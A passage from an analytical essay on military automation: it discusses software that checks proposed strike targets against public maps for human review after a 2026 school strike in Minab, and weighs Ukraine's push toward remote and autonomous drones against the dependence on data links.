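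Automation can also reduce errors while leaving the decision to people. After a strike in 2026 killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, the Pentagon announced an investigation. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope more automation could help correct targeting errors. Software might compare a proposed target with public maps and flag any discrepancy for a person to review. Whether this would have prevented the strike on the school depends on what went wrong there. The idea fits the evidence on transparency in the earlier section because it gives the reviewer a separate fact to check before authorising the strike.

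The argument that autonomy would protect operators is harder to dismiss. According to The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, wants to remove operators from the battlefield, first by letting them fly from anywhere in the country and eventually through full autonomy. The first step moves them out of danger without giving up human approval, but it makes them more dependent on a long data link, which adds delay and gives the enemy another target. Full autonomy would protect operators further only on missions that can't be flown over a data link from somewhere safe. Nobody has published how many such missions there are, or how many operators were lost on them.
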